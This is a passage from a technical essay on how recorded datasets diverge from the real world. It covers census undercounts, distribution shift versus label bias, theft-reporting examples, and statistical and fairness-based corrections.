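When a case is equally likely to come from either of two sources, the highest possible accuracy in guessing its source is (1 + total variation distance) / 2. For the occupation with 30% women in the world and 15% in the images, someone told only a person's gender does best by guessing "world" for a woman and "images" for a man, and will be right 57.5% of the time. A program's accuracy on new cases therefore sets a minimum for the distance between two datasets, and nobody has to choose categories in advance.

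The test does not show which collection is closer to the world. It also misses every error that the collections share. If all of them contain a tenth as many houses from Lagos as they should, that shortage does not help the program tell them apart. The program may also succeed by using details of no practical importance, such as how a website crops its photographs.

Shared errors are especially dangerous when the second dataset is a test for AI models. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe how researchers long assumed that good results on ImageNet, a large image collection, would mean good results on images in general. Branford and Kraft (2026) make a similar criticism of newer tests in *The Benchmark Trap*. They cite an analysis of 20 question sets for language models, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. As with the theft forecasts, a model trained on equally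 lopsided data will score well on such a test.

### The reference is a record too

A census also makes errors in recording a population. Some residents never return the form, some households leave out a child, and some people with two homes get counted twice. The US Census Bureau estimated that its 2020 census had a net undercount of about 5% for Hispanic residents and 3.3% for Black residents, and a net overcount of 1.6% for non-Hispanic White residents. A dataset that perfectly matched the census would reproduce these errors.

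The Census Bureau measures gaps in the census with a second, independent survey. Suppose the census lists 900 residents of a neighbourhood. The survey then finds 500 residents, and 450 of them are on the census list, so the census reached 90% of the people in the survey. If it also reached 90% of all residents, the neighbourhood has 1,000 residents.

This calculation assumes that people the census missed are no harder for the survey to find than people the census counted. If both miss another 100 people, perhaps because they are in the country illegally or have no fixed address, the true total is 1,100, but nothing in either source shows this. A third source could miss the same people, so comparing sources can't make the total certain.

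For many purposes, the reference figure doesn't have to be exact. If the official share of women in the invented occupation could be wrong by three percentage points either way, the true share is between 27% and 33%. The ratio for the images is then between 0.45 and 0.56, so women are clearly underrepresented across the whole range. If the images were 28% women, the same uncertainty would make it impossible to tell whether women were underrepresented or overrepresented. Bradley and colleagues used the same reasoning to check the official vaccination figures.

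A reference that shares the dataset's errors is a worse check than one with larger but unrelated errors. A household survey cannot reach people who sleep on the street, and they may also be unlikely to report a theft to the police. Thefts from them are then missing from both the police record and the survey meant to correct it, so the comparison makes the record look more complete than it is.

The best check on a record is a second source that people enter for different reasons. The United States got one by accident in 1940, when a military draft began a few months after the census. Young men could avoid the census more easily than draft registration, which was enforced with the threat of prison. About 3% more men registered than the census figures implied existed, and about 13% more Black men.

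## How the gap differs from distribution shift

Independent sources like the 1940 draft are rare. Engineers more often compare a dataset with newer data of the same kind, which a model receives once people start using it. They call a difference between the two a distribution shift. Both a shift and a gap between the record and the world can make a model wrong. Some causes produce both, but either can occur without the other.

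### Three kinds of shift

Let D(x, y) be how often input x and recorded answer y occur together in the training data, and let U(x, y) be how often they occur together in the data the model meets in use. A shift means that D and U differ. Since D(x, y) equals both D(x) × D(y | x) and D(y) × D(x | y), researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes three kinds:

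- Covariate shift: D(x) ≠ U(x), but D(y | x) = U(y | x). The mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs now receives cartoons.
- Label shift: D(y) ≠ U(y), but D(x | y) = U(x | y). Some answers become more common, but cases with the same answer look the same as before. For example, a disease spreads while its symptoms stay the same.
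- Concept shift: D(y | x) ≠ U(y | x). The right answer for the same input changes. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks.

Label shift usually changes the right answer for a given input too. Suppose 90% of people with flu have a fever, and 10% of people without flu have one. If 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, then half of the patients with a fever have flu. If 40% have flu, the figure rises to 86%, although flu causes fever no more often than before. The formula for concept shift would cover this case, but the chapter uses that name only for changes in what the labels mean.

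### Four combinations

A distribution shift is a difference between D and U, while the gap is a difference between D and W, which here means the population that the training data describe. The table gives an example of each combination of shift and gap, on the assumption that Boston and Indianapolis both keep accurate records.

| Case | Gap? | Shift? | Result of a test on records from use |
|---|---|---|---|
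| Accurate Boston data, used in Boston while conditions stay the same | No | No | A good score, which is deserved |
| Accurate Boston data, used in Indianapolis | No | Yes | A worse score, if the cities differ in ways that matter |
| The theft record, used next year in the same two districts | Yes | No | A good score, which is misleading |
| The theft record, used in a city with other crime and reporting rates | Yes | Yes | Usually a worse score, for a mixture of reasons |

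The Boston example comes from Suresh and Guttag, who class it as representation bias because they compare the training data with the people on whom the model will be used. By that standard, even a perfect record of Boston is biased if the model is used in Indianapolis. This use of "bias" is reasonable, but it groups a change of place with a fault in recording, and the two need different remedies. A company moving its model to Indianapolis needs data from there, however carefully Boston was recorded. The police in the invented city need a better way to count thefts, because newer data of the same kind would have the same fault.

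### Why a held-out test misses the gap

As in the theft forecasts, a held-out test set (records kept back from training) contains the same errors as the training data, because the same recording process produced both.

In the invented city, 10% of each district's residents are victims of theft in a year, if every theft has a different victim. With reporting rates of 60% in A and 30% in B, the record shows 6% in A and 3% in B, and a model trained on it predicts the same rates. If engineers hold out the data on 2,000 residents of each district, they will find about 120 recorded victims in A and 60 in B, as the model predicted. Statisticians call such a model calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 6% chance happen 6% of the time. But about 200 people in each group were actually victims.

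The wrong model also scores better on the test. The table compares the model with one that predicts the true rate, using the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a victim and 0 for anyone else).

| Predictions | Error measured against the record | Error measured against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6% in A and 3% in B | 0.0428 | 0.0933 |
| 10% in both districts | 0.0460 | 0.0900 |

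An engineer who chose between the two models using the held-out data would discard the correct one. A larger test set would only make the engineer more confident in this choice.

Even a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data or on a test set drawn in the same way, would reproduce the bias in the data, as Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*.

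Collecting fresh test data solves only part of the problem. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) criticizes the field for relying on standard datasets, which it calls "self-contained worlds". It argues that the only way to learn how a model performs in the real world is to test it on newly collected data from the population it will serve. Such a test can detect a shift, since testing the Boston model in Indianapolis would show whether it works there. But if the new theft data also come from victims' reports to the police, the model that predicts 6% and 3% will pass again.

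### Training on distorted labels and testing on clean ones

A test can reveal the gap only if its answers did not come from the same faulty process that produced the training data. Researchers rarely have such answers, so they often simulate the gap. They treat a dataset's labels as correct, distort the labels in a copy, train a model on the copy and compare its predictions with both sets of labels.

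Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used this approach to examine the common finding that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. They counted a model as fair if it gave the positive answer equally often in two groups. They used simulated data and records of defendants scored by COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Fairer models were sometimes less accurate when tested against the distorted labels, as earlier studies had found. But the same models were more accurate than the ordinary model when tested against the original labels, and their advantage grew as the distorted labels became more biased.

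Testing models against a flawed record can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 500 qualified people, but the record wrongly lists 100 of the qualified people in one group as unqualified. A model that accepts exactly the qualified people makes no real mistakes, but is marked wrong 100 times when checked against the record. A model that copies the record gets a perfect score, even though it rejects 100 qualified people.

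Wick and colleagues assumed that the two groups have equal true rates, so their experiment does not show that fairness always improves accuracy. They removed some cases from the COMPAS data to make this assumption hold. When they left the rates unequal, fairness at first reduced accuracy even against the original labels, and improved it only once the labels were heavily distorted. They also assumed that the original COMPAS labels are correct, although these record arrests rather than crimes.

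In another experiment, Wick and colleagues distorted the labels by a fixed amount. They also made positive cases from one group scarcer, but only in the training data. This time the ordinary model's accuracy fell on both the distorted and the clean test labels. The test could detect the missing cases because the test set still contained them, but it had missed label errors that the test set shared with the training data.

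The mathematics in *How to be fair?* (2024) helps explain the difference. Distorting labels does not change which people are in the data or what their files contain. Calculating the difference in a model's acceptance rates between groups does not require labels, so the result is the same on the distorted data as on the clean data. Selection changes who is in the data, so even this measure can be wrong.

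Real datasets with two sets of labels are rare. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one in which people had guessed how students would do at school. They trained models on the guesses and tested them on the students' actual results, so that a fairer model would not lose accuracy just for departing from biased guesses. This is more realistic than a simulation because real people made the errors. But the dataset covers only 856 students, and Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results probably still contain some bias.

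Faulty test labels can also hide a worsening problem. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained programs to mark out regions in photographs of faces. They shrank the marked regions in some photographs of women and left those of men unchanged. The table shows how much worse the programs did on women than on men, in percentage points of overlap with the marked regions.

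| Share of women's pictures with shrunken regions | Gap measured with the faulty labels | Gap measured with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |

Anyone who had only the faulty labels would think the program had become slightly fairer, although the true gap had tripled. The faulty labels exaggerated the gap in one case and understated it in the other, so no fixed adjustment to the measured gap would have corrected both.

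The damage from bad labels also depends on how well a model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker studied 11 pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient characteristic such as age or sex. In each, they relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on correct labels. In chest X-rays, from which software can easily predict a patient's age, sex and race, the models tended to perform worse on the mislabelled group. In datasets where the group was harder to recognize, such as sex in photographs of the retina, they found no statistically significant loss. A model that cannot recognize the group has to learn one rule for everybody, and the other group's correct labels help keep that rule accurate. The theft model lacks this protection because its only input is the district.

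*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared mislabelling with a shortage of data. Changing positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group's training data harmed fairness considerably more than leaving out members of that group. Even a low rate of mislabelling could have a sizeable effect.

### When only the recording changes

A shift can also occur while the world stays the same. Suppose a new telephone line raises reporting in district B from 30% to 60%, and thefts there stay at 1,000 a year. The police now record 600 thefts in B instead of 300, which narrows the gap. The record still misses 40% of all thefts, but it now correctly shows equal numbers in the two districts.

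A model trained on the old record predicts about 300 recorded thefts in B, and chance would typically change that number by only about 17. A program that monitors the model for distribution shift will therefore raise an alarm. The alarm is correct, because the recorded rate in B has risen from 3% to 6%, but it does not identify the cause. If the police mistake the rise for a crime wave, they will send extra patrols for an increase in theft that never happened. If an engineer assumes the new figures are faulty and scales them down to match the old ones, this will restore the original error.

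The standard response to a shift is to retrain the model on the new data. That helps here, because the retrained model will rate the two districts as equally dangerous. But if reporting had instead risen in A, from 60% to 90%, the shift would have triggered the same alarm, and retraining would have produced a model that rated A as three times as dangerous as B.

Brown and Dai (2020), in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, use medical diagnosis to distinguish label shift, in which a disease becomes more common, from label bias, in which doctors miss the disease in a certain percentage of sick women. Such bias can continue for years without any shift. They also describe the combination in the telephone example, where the distribution of true labels stays the same but people start to make different labelling errors, which looks like label shift. Most of the fairness methods they tested coped well with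 new label errors, but with one method, some kinds of mislabelled test data could make a model look unfair when it was fair according to the true labels.

The American crime survey's new questionnaire would also have triggered a monitor for distribution shift, because it raised the estimate of "other thefts" by about a third even though only the questions had changed.

Two changes can also cancel out. If thefts in B double to 2,000 while reporting halves to 15%, the police still record 300. The monitor raises no alert, even though the number of unrecorded thefts in B has risen from 700 to 1,700.

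### Where the two problems overlap

Selection can cause a gap and a shift at once. If a case's chance of entering the record depends only on its input x, the mix of inputs in D differs from that in W, but the answers for each input are still right on average. Using the model on the whole population then produces covariate shift.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A program could easily separate the two groups, because they differed in age, hormones, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. The chapter calls this extreme covariate shift. It is also a gap, because healthy older men exist and the record left them out. A test on held-out samples would have shown nearly perfect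 accuracy, but a trial on real patients would have exposed the problem, because they would not have been selected in the same way. In general, a gap shows up as a shift when the data in use are recorded by a different process from the training data.

The overlap is more confusing when a case's chance of entering the record also depends on the answer. With R = 1 for recorded cases, as before,

D(y | x) = W(y | x) × P(R = 1 | x, y) / P(R = 1 | x).

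In the earlier loan example, the officer lent to half of the applicants but to only five of the 30 who would have defaulted. The formula therefore gives a recorded default rate of 0.15 × (1/6) / (1/2), or 5%. When the bank then lends to everyone, the recorded rate rises to 15% and a monitor would report a concept shift, although the applicants have not changed. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, warn that missing outcomes can create the appearance of concept shift.

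Missing outcomes also cause covariate shift when some kinds of people have no recorded outcomes at all. Mitchell and colleagues describe fitting a model to defendants whom judges released and then applying it to all defendants, including kinds of people whom no judge had released. The model has to extrapolate to these people, and models often extrapolate badly.

Hospitals face both problems when they adopt a model developed elsewhere. The new hospital may have older patients, and the old hospital knows the result of a blood test only if a doctor ordered it. Ulichney and Coston show how to estimate the model's average error in the new hospital by giving each patient with a known result a weight of

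[U(x) / D(x)] × [1 / P(R = 1 | x)].

Here D(x) covers all patients in the old hospital, whether or not they had the test. If patients over 80 are twice as common in the new hospital, and the old one tested half of its patients over 80, each tested patient in that group gets a weight of 2 × 2, or 4. The full method adds a step that makes it less sensitive to errors in these weights.

A test of this combined method used records from American intensive care units, with simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. A leading method that corrects only for covariate shift gave biased estimates in every hospital. A method that corrects only for missing labels was about right in a hospital that resembled the original, but biased in three that did not. The combined method had the least bias in those three, though in some of them a simpler method had a similar typical error.

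All these methods assume that the patient's file contains everything that affected both the doctor's decision to order a test and the test's result. In another simulation, Ulichney and Coston added a hidden factor that affected both, and every method became more biased as that factor grew stronger. When they applied the methods to real laboratory results, the estimates sometimes disagreed. The researchers could not determine which estimate was closest to the truth, because nobody knows what the tests that doctors never ordered would have shown.

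### Is the gap just another shift?

A critic could say the distinction is unnecessary. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. If a model is supposed to be right about the world, people should test it on the world. The test distribution is then W, and the gap between D and W is a distribution shift.

Several researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this gap. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) allows the target distribution to be the real world and the training data a biased sample of it, and calls the difference between them the distribution shift. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (2022) attributes many instances of algorithmic bias to shift between the training data and the real-world data on which a model is used. Jones and Glocker go further and convert any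 fairness problem into a shift problem. They imagine a dataset free of all unfair influences and define the fairest model as the one that would perform best on it.

*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) argues that problems in fairness and distribution shift often have the same mathematical structure, so methods developed for one can work for the other. On problems the paper's theory treats as equivalent, accuracy for the worst-off group differed by less than 3%.

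The theft example has three distributions: the training data, next year's police records (U), and the world (W). U matches the training data, but W does not. It is mathematically valid to choose W as the test distribution and say that the theft model suffers from a shift, but explaining why the model still passes every test on new data requires distinguishing W from U again.

The standard methods for handling shift also need data that may not exist. To correct for covariate shift, engineers weight each training example by the frequency of its input in the target distribution divided by its frequency in the training data. In the theft example, the input is the district, and half of the residents live in each district in both the record and the world. Every weight is therefore 1, and the model still predicts 6% and 3%. The whole error is in y given x. When that relationship changes drastically,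 *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends collecting new labels and training again, but the police's new labels would come from the same kind of reports as the old ones.

Correct labels may be impossible to obtain even after years of use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that collecting them can be difficult, expensive or unethical, because it may require knowing outcomes that never happened. To find out whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime, for example, a court would have had to release that person. Jones and Glocker's dataset without unfair influences may be entirely hypothetical, in which case nobody could collect it.

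This reply concerns the available evidence, and it has exceptions. Victim surveys or laboratory tests can sometimes supply labels from the world, and correcting a gap then takes the same calculation as correcting a shift. Engineers may also lack labels when they face an ordinary shift, as Ulichney and Coston did in the new hospitals. Treating the gap as a shift is therefore harmless where someone can sample W, but it is misleading where it suggests that continued use of a model will eventually reveal its errors.

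Another difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single deployment distribution. People use the same language model to write fiction, summarize contracts and ask about their health, and the mix of uses keeps changing. Suppose its training text includes news articles in which homicide appears far more often than heart disease. Those proportions may suit someone who wants help drafting a crime report, but they are badly wrong for someone who asks what people in the United States usually die of. The distribution shift differs between these two users, while the gap between the articles and the death statistics is the same for both.

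The critic can rightly answer that measuring the gap also requires choosing a target population, because W depends on it. The articles might, for example, match deaths among some narrow group much better than deaths in the whole country. But the question about causes of death specifies the population, no matter who asks it or how often, so an analyst can measure the gap for that question without knowing how people will use the model in general.

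In their "no fair lunch" argument, Jones and Glocker hold that no model can be perfect in every possible setting, and that the same training data are compatible with opposing accounts of how they came about. Anyone who calls a model biased or unbiased therefore has to choose a setting and make assumptions about how the data were recorded first. Describing the problem as a distribution shift does not avoid this choice.

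### Which tools detect which problem

The last column of this table concerns a stable gap, one that is the same in training and in use.

| Check | Detects a shift? | Detects a stable gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on held-out records | No | No |
| Comparing inputs in training and in use | Yes, if the inputs change | No |
| Comparing predictions with outcomes recorded in use | Yes, if the recorded outcomes no longer fit the predictions | No |
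| Looking for labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions | No | Sometimes, if the errors are inconsistent |
| Comparing records with an independent source or correct labels | Only if someone repeats the comparison | Yes, apart from errors that both share |

Comparing inputs is often the easiest way to look for a shift because it does not require labels. Engineers can train a program to tell training inputs from new ones, much as researchers trained programs to recognize which collection a picture came from. If the program does no better than chance, the test provides no evidence of covariate shift, but the relation between inputs and labels may still have changed. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa while the pictures stay the same, so comparing the pictures would not reveal the change.

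Engineers can sometimes detect label shift before they have any new labels. Suppose a diagnostic program flags 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy people in held-out data. If it flags 22% of new patients, and the symptoms of the disease have not changed, then about 20% of the new patients are sick, because 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22. However, the 90% and the 5% come from recorded diagnoses. If doctors often miss the disease, the 20% is the share of patients whom doctors would diagnose, and the share who are sick may be much higher.

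Newer tools are meant to measure how much of a shift lies in the inputs and how much in the relation between inputs and answers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tested its method on artificial data in which that relation had changed by exactly 1. The method overestimated the change by 0.14 when the random noise in the labels had a standard deviation of 0.5, and by more than 10 when the standard deviation was 10. Noisy labels can therefore make a small shift look much larger. Even an accurate estimate would not show whether the world had changed or only the way people recorded it.

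Parikh and colleagues developed a check for faulty labels that does not require correct ones. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count how often its confident predictions conflict with the labels. When they shrank the marked regions in half of the photographs of women, the conflict rate for women's photographs rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the rate for men's stayed at about 3%. When they shrank the regions in all the women's photographs, the signal weakened because the model had learned the error. Conflicts can also arise because the model is wrong or some photographs are harder than others, so Parikh and colleagues treat them as a reason to inspect the labels, not as proof of bias.

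The police need an outside source to detect a stable and consistent error, such as the underreporting of theft. If they compare their records with an annual survey of victims, they can usually work out what has changed. When recorded thefts in B double but the survey's estimate stays the same, reporting has probably risen. When both double, theft has probably doubled. When the survey's estimate doubles but recorded thefts stay the same, theft has probably risen while reporting has fallen, which the police could not have detected from their own records alone.

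## What can be corrected and what cannot

A police force that compares its records with a victim survey may learn that the records are wrong, but it still has to work out the right figures. Several methods can supply them. Each adds an assumption about how the records were produced, and the accuracy of the corrected figures depends on that assumption.

### Weighting

An analyst has 1,000 records, 800 from one group and 200 from another, and knows from a census that each group is half of the population. The analyst can weight each record by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the data. Records from the first group get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and records from the second get 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. Each group then counts as 500 records.

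The price is more chance error, because half of the estimate now depends on 200 people. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640.

Meng extends the identity for the error of an average to weighted data:

error = ρ × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ.

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and ρ is now the correlation between the value of interest and the weight a person receives. People outside the record have a weight of zero. In this example CV² is 0.5625, which raises the middle term by 25% if the record covers a small part of the population. Weighting then reduces the error only if it shrinks ρ by more than a fifth.

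Whether ρ shrinks depends on whether the 200 records resemble the people they represent. Suppose 60% of the group with 800 records and 30% of the group with 200 are vaccinated. The two groups are equally large in the population, so the true average is 45%. The 800 records are typical of their group, but the 200 may not be.

| Vaccinated among the 200 | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate | Truth |
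|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| 70% | 62% | 65% | 45% |

In the last row, weighting makes the estimate worse by giving more influence to the least typical people. A situation like the one in the middle row probably explains why the large vaccination surveys stayed wrong after weighting.

In principle, an analyst could avoid this by weighting each person by 1 divided by that person's chance of entering the record. Meng objects that these chances are never known for data nobody sampled at random, and that mistakes about small chances do great damage. Someone with a 2% chance should get a weight of 50, but if the analyst estimates the chance at 1%, the weight becomes 100.

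Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether, because there are no records to weight. The data may not even show that the group is missing. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) describes burglary counts compiled from insurance claims, in which households without insurance appear to have had no burglaries. These households tend to be poor and may also lack alarms, so an analyst would find many homes with no alarm and no recorded burglaries, and would underestimate the benefit of an alarm.

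Basiri and Brunsdon suggest a model that allows for more zeros than chance would produce. If π is the chance that a zero comes from exclusion and λ is the average count otherwise, the share of zeros is π + (1 − π)e^(−λ). When λ is 1, chance alone produces zeros in 37% of areas. If 60% of areas have no recorded burglaries, then with the same λ, the estimate of π is about 37%. But some of the extra zeros could be areas that really are safe, and Basiri and Brunsdon accept that the model is only a partial correction.

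### Dividing by the reporting rate

The theft totals are easy to correct if the police know what share of thefts victims report. Dividing the recorded thefts by that share gives 1,000 thefts in each district (600 / 0.6 in A and 300 / 0.3 in B). The calculation can't identify the missing thefts or what was stolen.

A similar calculation works when a record also contains false cases. In the earlier disease example, the record included 60% of one group's true cases and wrongly listed 5% of its healthy people, which produced a recorded rate of 16%. Subtracting 5% from 16% and dividing by 0.6 − 0.05 gives the true rate of 20%.

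The correction is least reliable where reporting is lowest. If the true reporting rates are five percentage points below the figures the police use, A had 1,091 thefts and B had 1,200, so the estimate of 1,000 is 91 too low for A and 200 too low for B. Published rates can also change quickly. According to Tapp and Coen, the 2023 survey found that victims or others in the United States reported 42% of robberies to the police, and the 2024 survey found 73%, a statistically significant difference. A hundred reported robberies would give an estimate of 236 robberies at the 2023 rate and 136 at the 2024 rate.

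### One equation with two unknowns

When nobody knows the reporting rate, the true rate can't be calculated from the recorded rate. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the reporting rate, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. A recorded rate of 6% is equally consistent with a true rate of 10% with 60% of cases reported, 12% with 50% reported, or 6% with all cases reported.

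Strong assumptions about the world can sometimes substitute for outside data. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) shows that in simple models of an epidemic, under-reported counts behave differently over time from complete counts of the same size. For instance, if the expected number of cases each week is a constant plus 0.8 times the previous week's cases, the correlation between weekly counts is 0.8 for neighbouring weeks and 0.64 for weeks two apart. If the authorities record each case with a probability of 50%, the random omissions weaken both correlations by the same factor, to about 0.59 and 0.47. In this model, complete counts with a correlation of 0.59 between neighbouring weeks would have a correlation of only 0.35 at two weeks, so the higher value of 0.47 indicates that cases are missing.

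An analyst who ignores the omissions will underestimate how fast the disease spreads, and the paper proves that this error grows as reporting gets worse. According to the paper, its examples are too simple for real situations. Real epidemics have holidays, weather and changes in testing, any of which could weaken the correlations even in a complete record.

### Evidence that breaks the tie

A victim survey gives a direct estimate of the reporting rate. If 10% of residents tell interviewers that they were victims and the police record shows 6%, the reporting rate is 60%. This works only if the survey is accurate, and surveys on sensitive subjects disagree widely. *Assessing methodological differences in estimating exposure to intimate-partner violence against women* compared seven Brazilian data sources. National estimates of the share of women who had experienced physical violence from a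 partner ranged from 0.4% to 13.0% across sources and age groups. Some of that range is a real difference between younger and older women, but the sources also used different questionnaires, interview settings and recall periods.

A second list can do the same job, by the method that the Census Bureau uses to check its census. Suppose insurers know of 200 thefts in district A, and 120 of them are also in the police record. That is 60%, so the 600 thefts in the police record imply a total of 600 / 0.6 = 1,000. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If insurers ask for a police report before they pay, perhaps 180 of their 200 thefts will be in the police record, and the estimate drops to 667.

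Some records contain their own second source, because several people report the same event. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used these duplicate reports to study calls to New York's parks department about street trees. They proved that without the duplicates, nobody could separate how often trees fall from how often people report them. The first call establishes that a problem exists. Later calls, counted until an inspection or another cutoff, show how fast people report problems of that kind. If 20 problems are each followed for 10 days after the first call and receive 50 further calls in total, the rate is 50 / (20 × 10), or one call per problem every four days. The average wait before the first call is then also four days, and a problem that lasts ten days has an 8% chance of never being reported.

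Liu and colleagues used 223,416 requests made between 2017 and 2020 to estimate that a typical hazardous tree in poor condition waits 2.2 days for a first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less urgent problems with roots and pavements, the estimated waits are 111 and 221 days. The ratio of about two between the boroughs is more reliable than the number of days. In the fitted model, about two thirds of problems attract no further calls for reasons other than chance, but the delays are calculated from the calling rate alone, so real waits may be longer.

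The method needs people to report independently. That is plausible for a fallen tree on a public street, but not for bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected talk to each other. Most thefts have a single victim, so police records of theft contain few useful duplicates.

### Borrowing from another group

Another way to break the tie is to assume that something is the same in every group. In *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2024), Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson assume that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to be victims of violence, whichever group they belong to. They also assume that doctors never diagnose violence in patients who haven't experienced it, and that within each group, every true case is equally likely to be diagnosed.

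| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with injuries | 20% | 40% |
| Diagnosed, among the injured | 20% | 10% |
| Diagnosed, among the rest | 2% | 1% |
| Diagnosed overall | 5.6% | 4.6% |

Group 2 receives half as many diagnoses as group 1 for the same symptoms. If those symptoms are equally strong evidence of violence in both groups, doctors must be recognizing half as large a share of group 2's cases. Doubling group 2's overall rate to 9.2% corrects for this difference. Violence is then about 1.6 times as common in group 2 as in group 1, although group 2's recorded rate is lower. The true rates remain unknown, because the table would look the same whether doctors recognized half of group 1's cases or a quarter of them.

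Shanmugam and colleagues applied a full version of this method to women's visits in a national sample of American emergency departments. They estimated that partner violence is 2.44 times as common among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as among other patients. In a separate dataset from a Boston hospital, the ratio was 2.65. The correction mattered most for income, where raw diagnoses showed no consistent trend but the corrected estimates fell as income rose, in line with earlier research. This agreement is encouraging but only indirect evidence that the correction works, since nobody has the true figures for these patients.

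Researchers therefore often test such methods by hiding cases they already know about. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) takes crashes that the police recorded as involving animals, relabels 25%, 50% or 75% of them as ordinary crashes, and compares the estimated shortfall with the known one. A method that passes this test can find omissions like those the researchers created, but real omissions may follow a different pattern, for example if officers mostly leave out crashes in which the animal ran away.

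*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* also uses other groups for comparison. It searches for districts whose crime records differ from those of similar districts, so it would miss any under-reporting that all the matched districts share.

### When a fairness rule repairs the data

Wick and colleagues found that a fairness rule can lower a model's accuracy on a faulty record while raising its accuracy in the world. One such rule, equal opportunity, requires a model to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that under certain conditions this rule recovers the best possible classifier exactly.

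In this invented case, a lender's record has lost two thirds of the qualified applicants in group B and nobody else.

| | Strong file, qualified | Strong file, unqualified | Weak file, qualified | Weak file, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, in reality and in the record | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Group B in reality | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Group B in the record | 100 | 150 | 50 | 300 |

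The best policy is to accept everyone with a strong file. But most people in B with strong files are recorded as unqualified, so a model that minimizes recorded errors will reject all of B, which makes 150 recorded errors instead of 200.

Equal opportunity blocks this. A model that rejects all of B's qualified applicants must also reject all of A's, which adds 300 errors in A and removes only 50 in B. Accepting the strong files satisfies the rule because it accepts two thirds of the recorded qualified people in each group (600 of 900 in A and 100 of 150 in B). Of all the policies that satisfy the rule, it also makes the fewest recorded errors, so training selects it without an estimate of how many applicants are missing.

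Blum and Stangl state when this works. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the share of people whose files are misleading, here a third. The record keeps a fraction β₊ of B's qualified people and β₋ of its unqualified people, then mislabels a fraction ν of the remaining qualified ones. The model avoids rejecting everybody if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0,

and a similar inequality stops it from accepting everybody. If B is at most a quarter of the population and fewer than a third of files are misleading, both hold however much of B's data is missing or mislabelled. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in this setting, and extended the result to files that are more misleading for some people than for others.

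The remedy fails when the inequality does not hold. If group A had only 240 people, rejecting all of them would add 40 errors, fewer than the 50 saved in B, so the model would reject everybody in both groups.

The theorem also assumes that the groups are equally qualified, that files are equally informative for both, and that the missing people are a random selection of B's qualified members. The lender can't check these assumptions from the record. B's row would look identical if the group had 600 applicants, 150 of them qualified, and nobody was missing. Rejecting all of B would then be the most accurate policy, and the fairness rule would cause 50 extra errors. The assumption of equal qualification plays the same role here as the assumption that symptoms had equal meaning did for the emergency departments, and it needs evidence from outside the record. Blum and Stangl point to offences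 that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates.

Not every fairness rule works in this example. A rule that requires equal acceptance rates across all applicants would forbid the best policy, which accepts 50% of A but only 42% of the people recorded in B. Equalized odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity, also requires a model to accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. It recovers the best policy here, but fails once the record mislabels some of B's qualified people. Blum and Stangl also considered reweighting B's records until the share labelled qualified matches A's. This works if people are missing or if labels are wrong, but it can fail if both problems occur. Suppose B has 400 applicants, 100 of them qualified, and the record mislabels half of the qualified people and loses 200 of the unqualified ones.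 Of the 200 people left in the record, 50 are labelled qualified, which is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing.

Liao and Naghizadeh conclude that a fairness rule chosen without considering how the data is flawed can make decisions less fair than using no rule.

### New data, generated data and documentation

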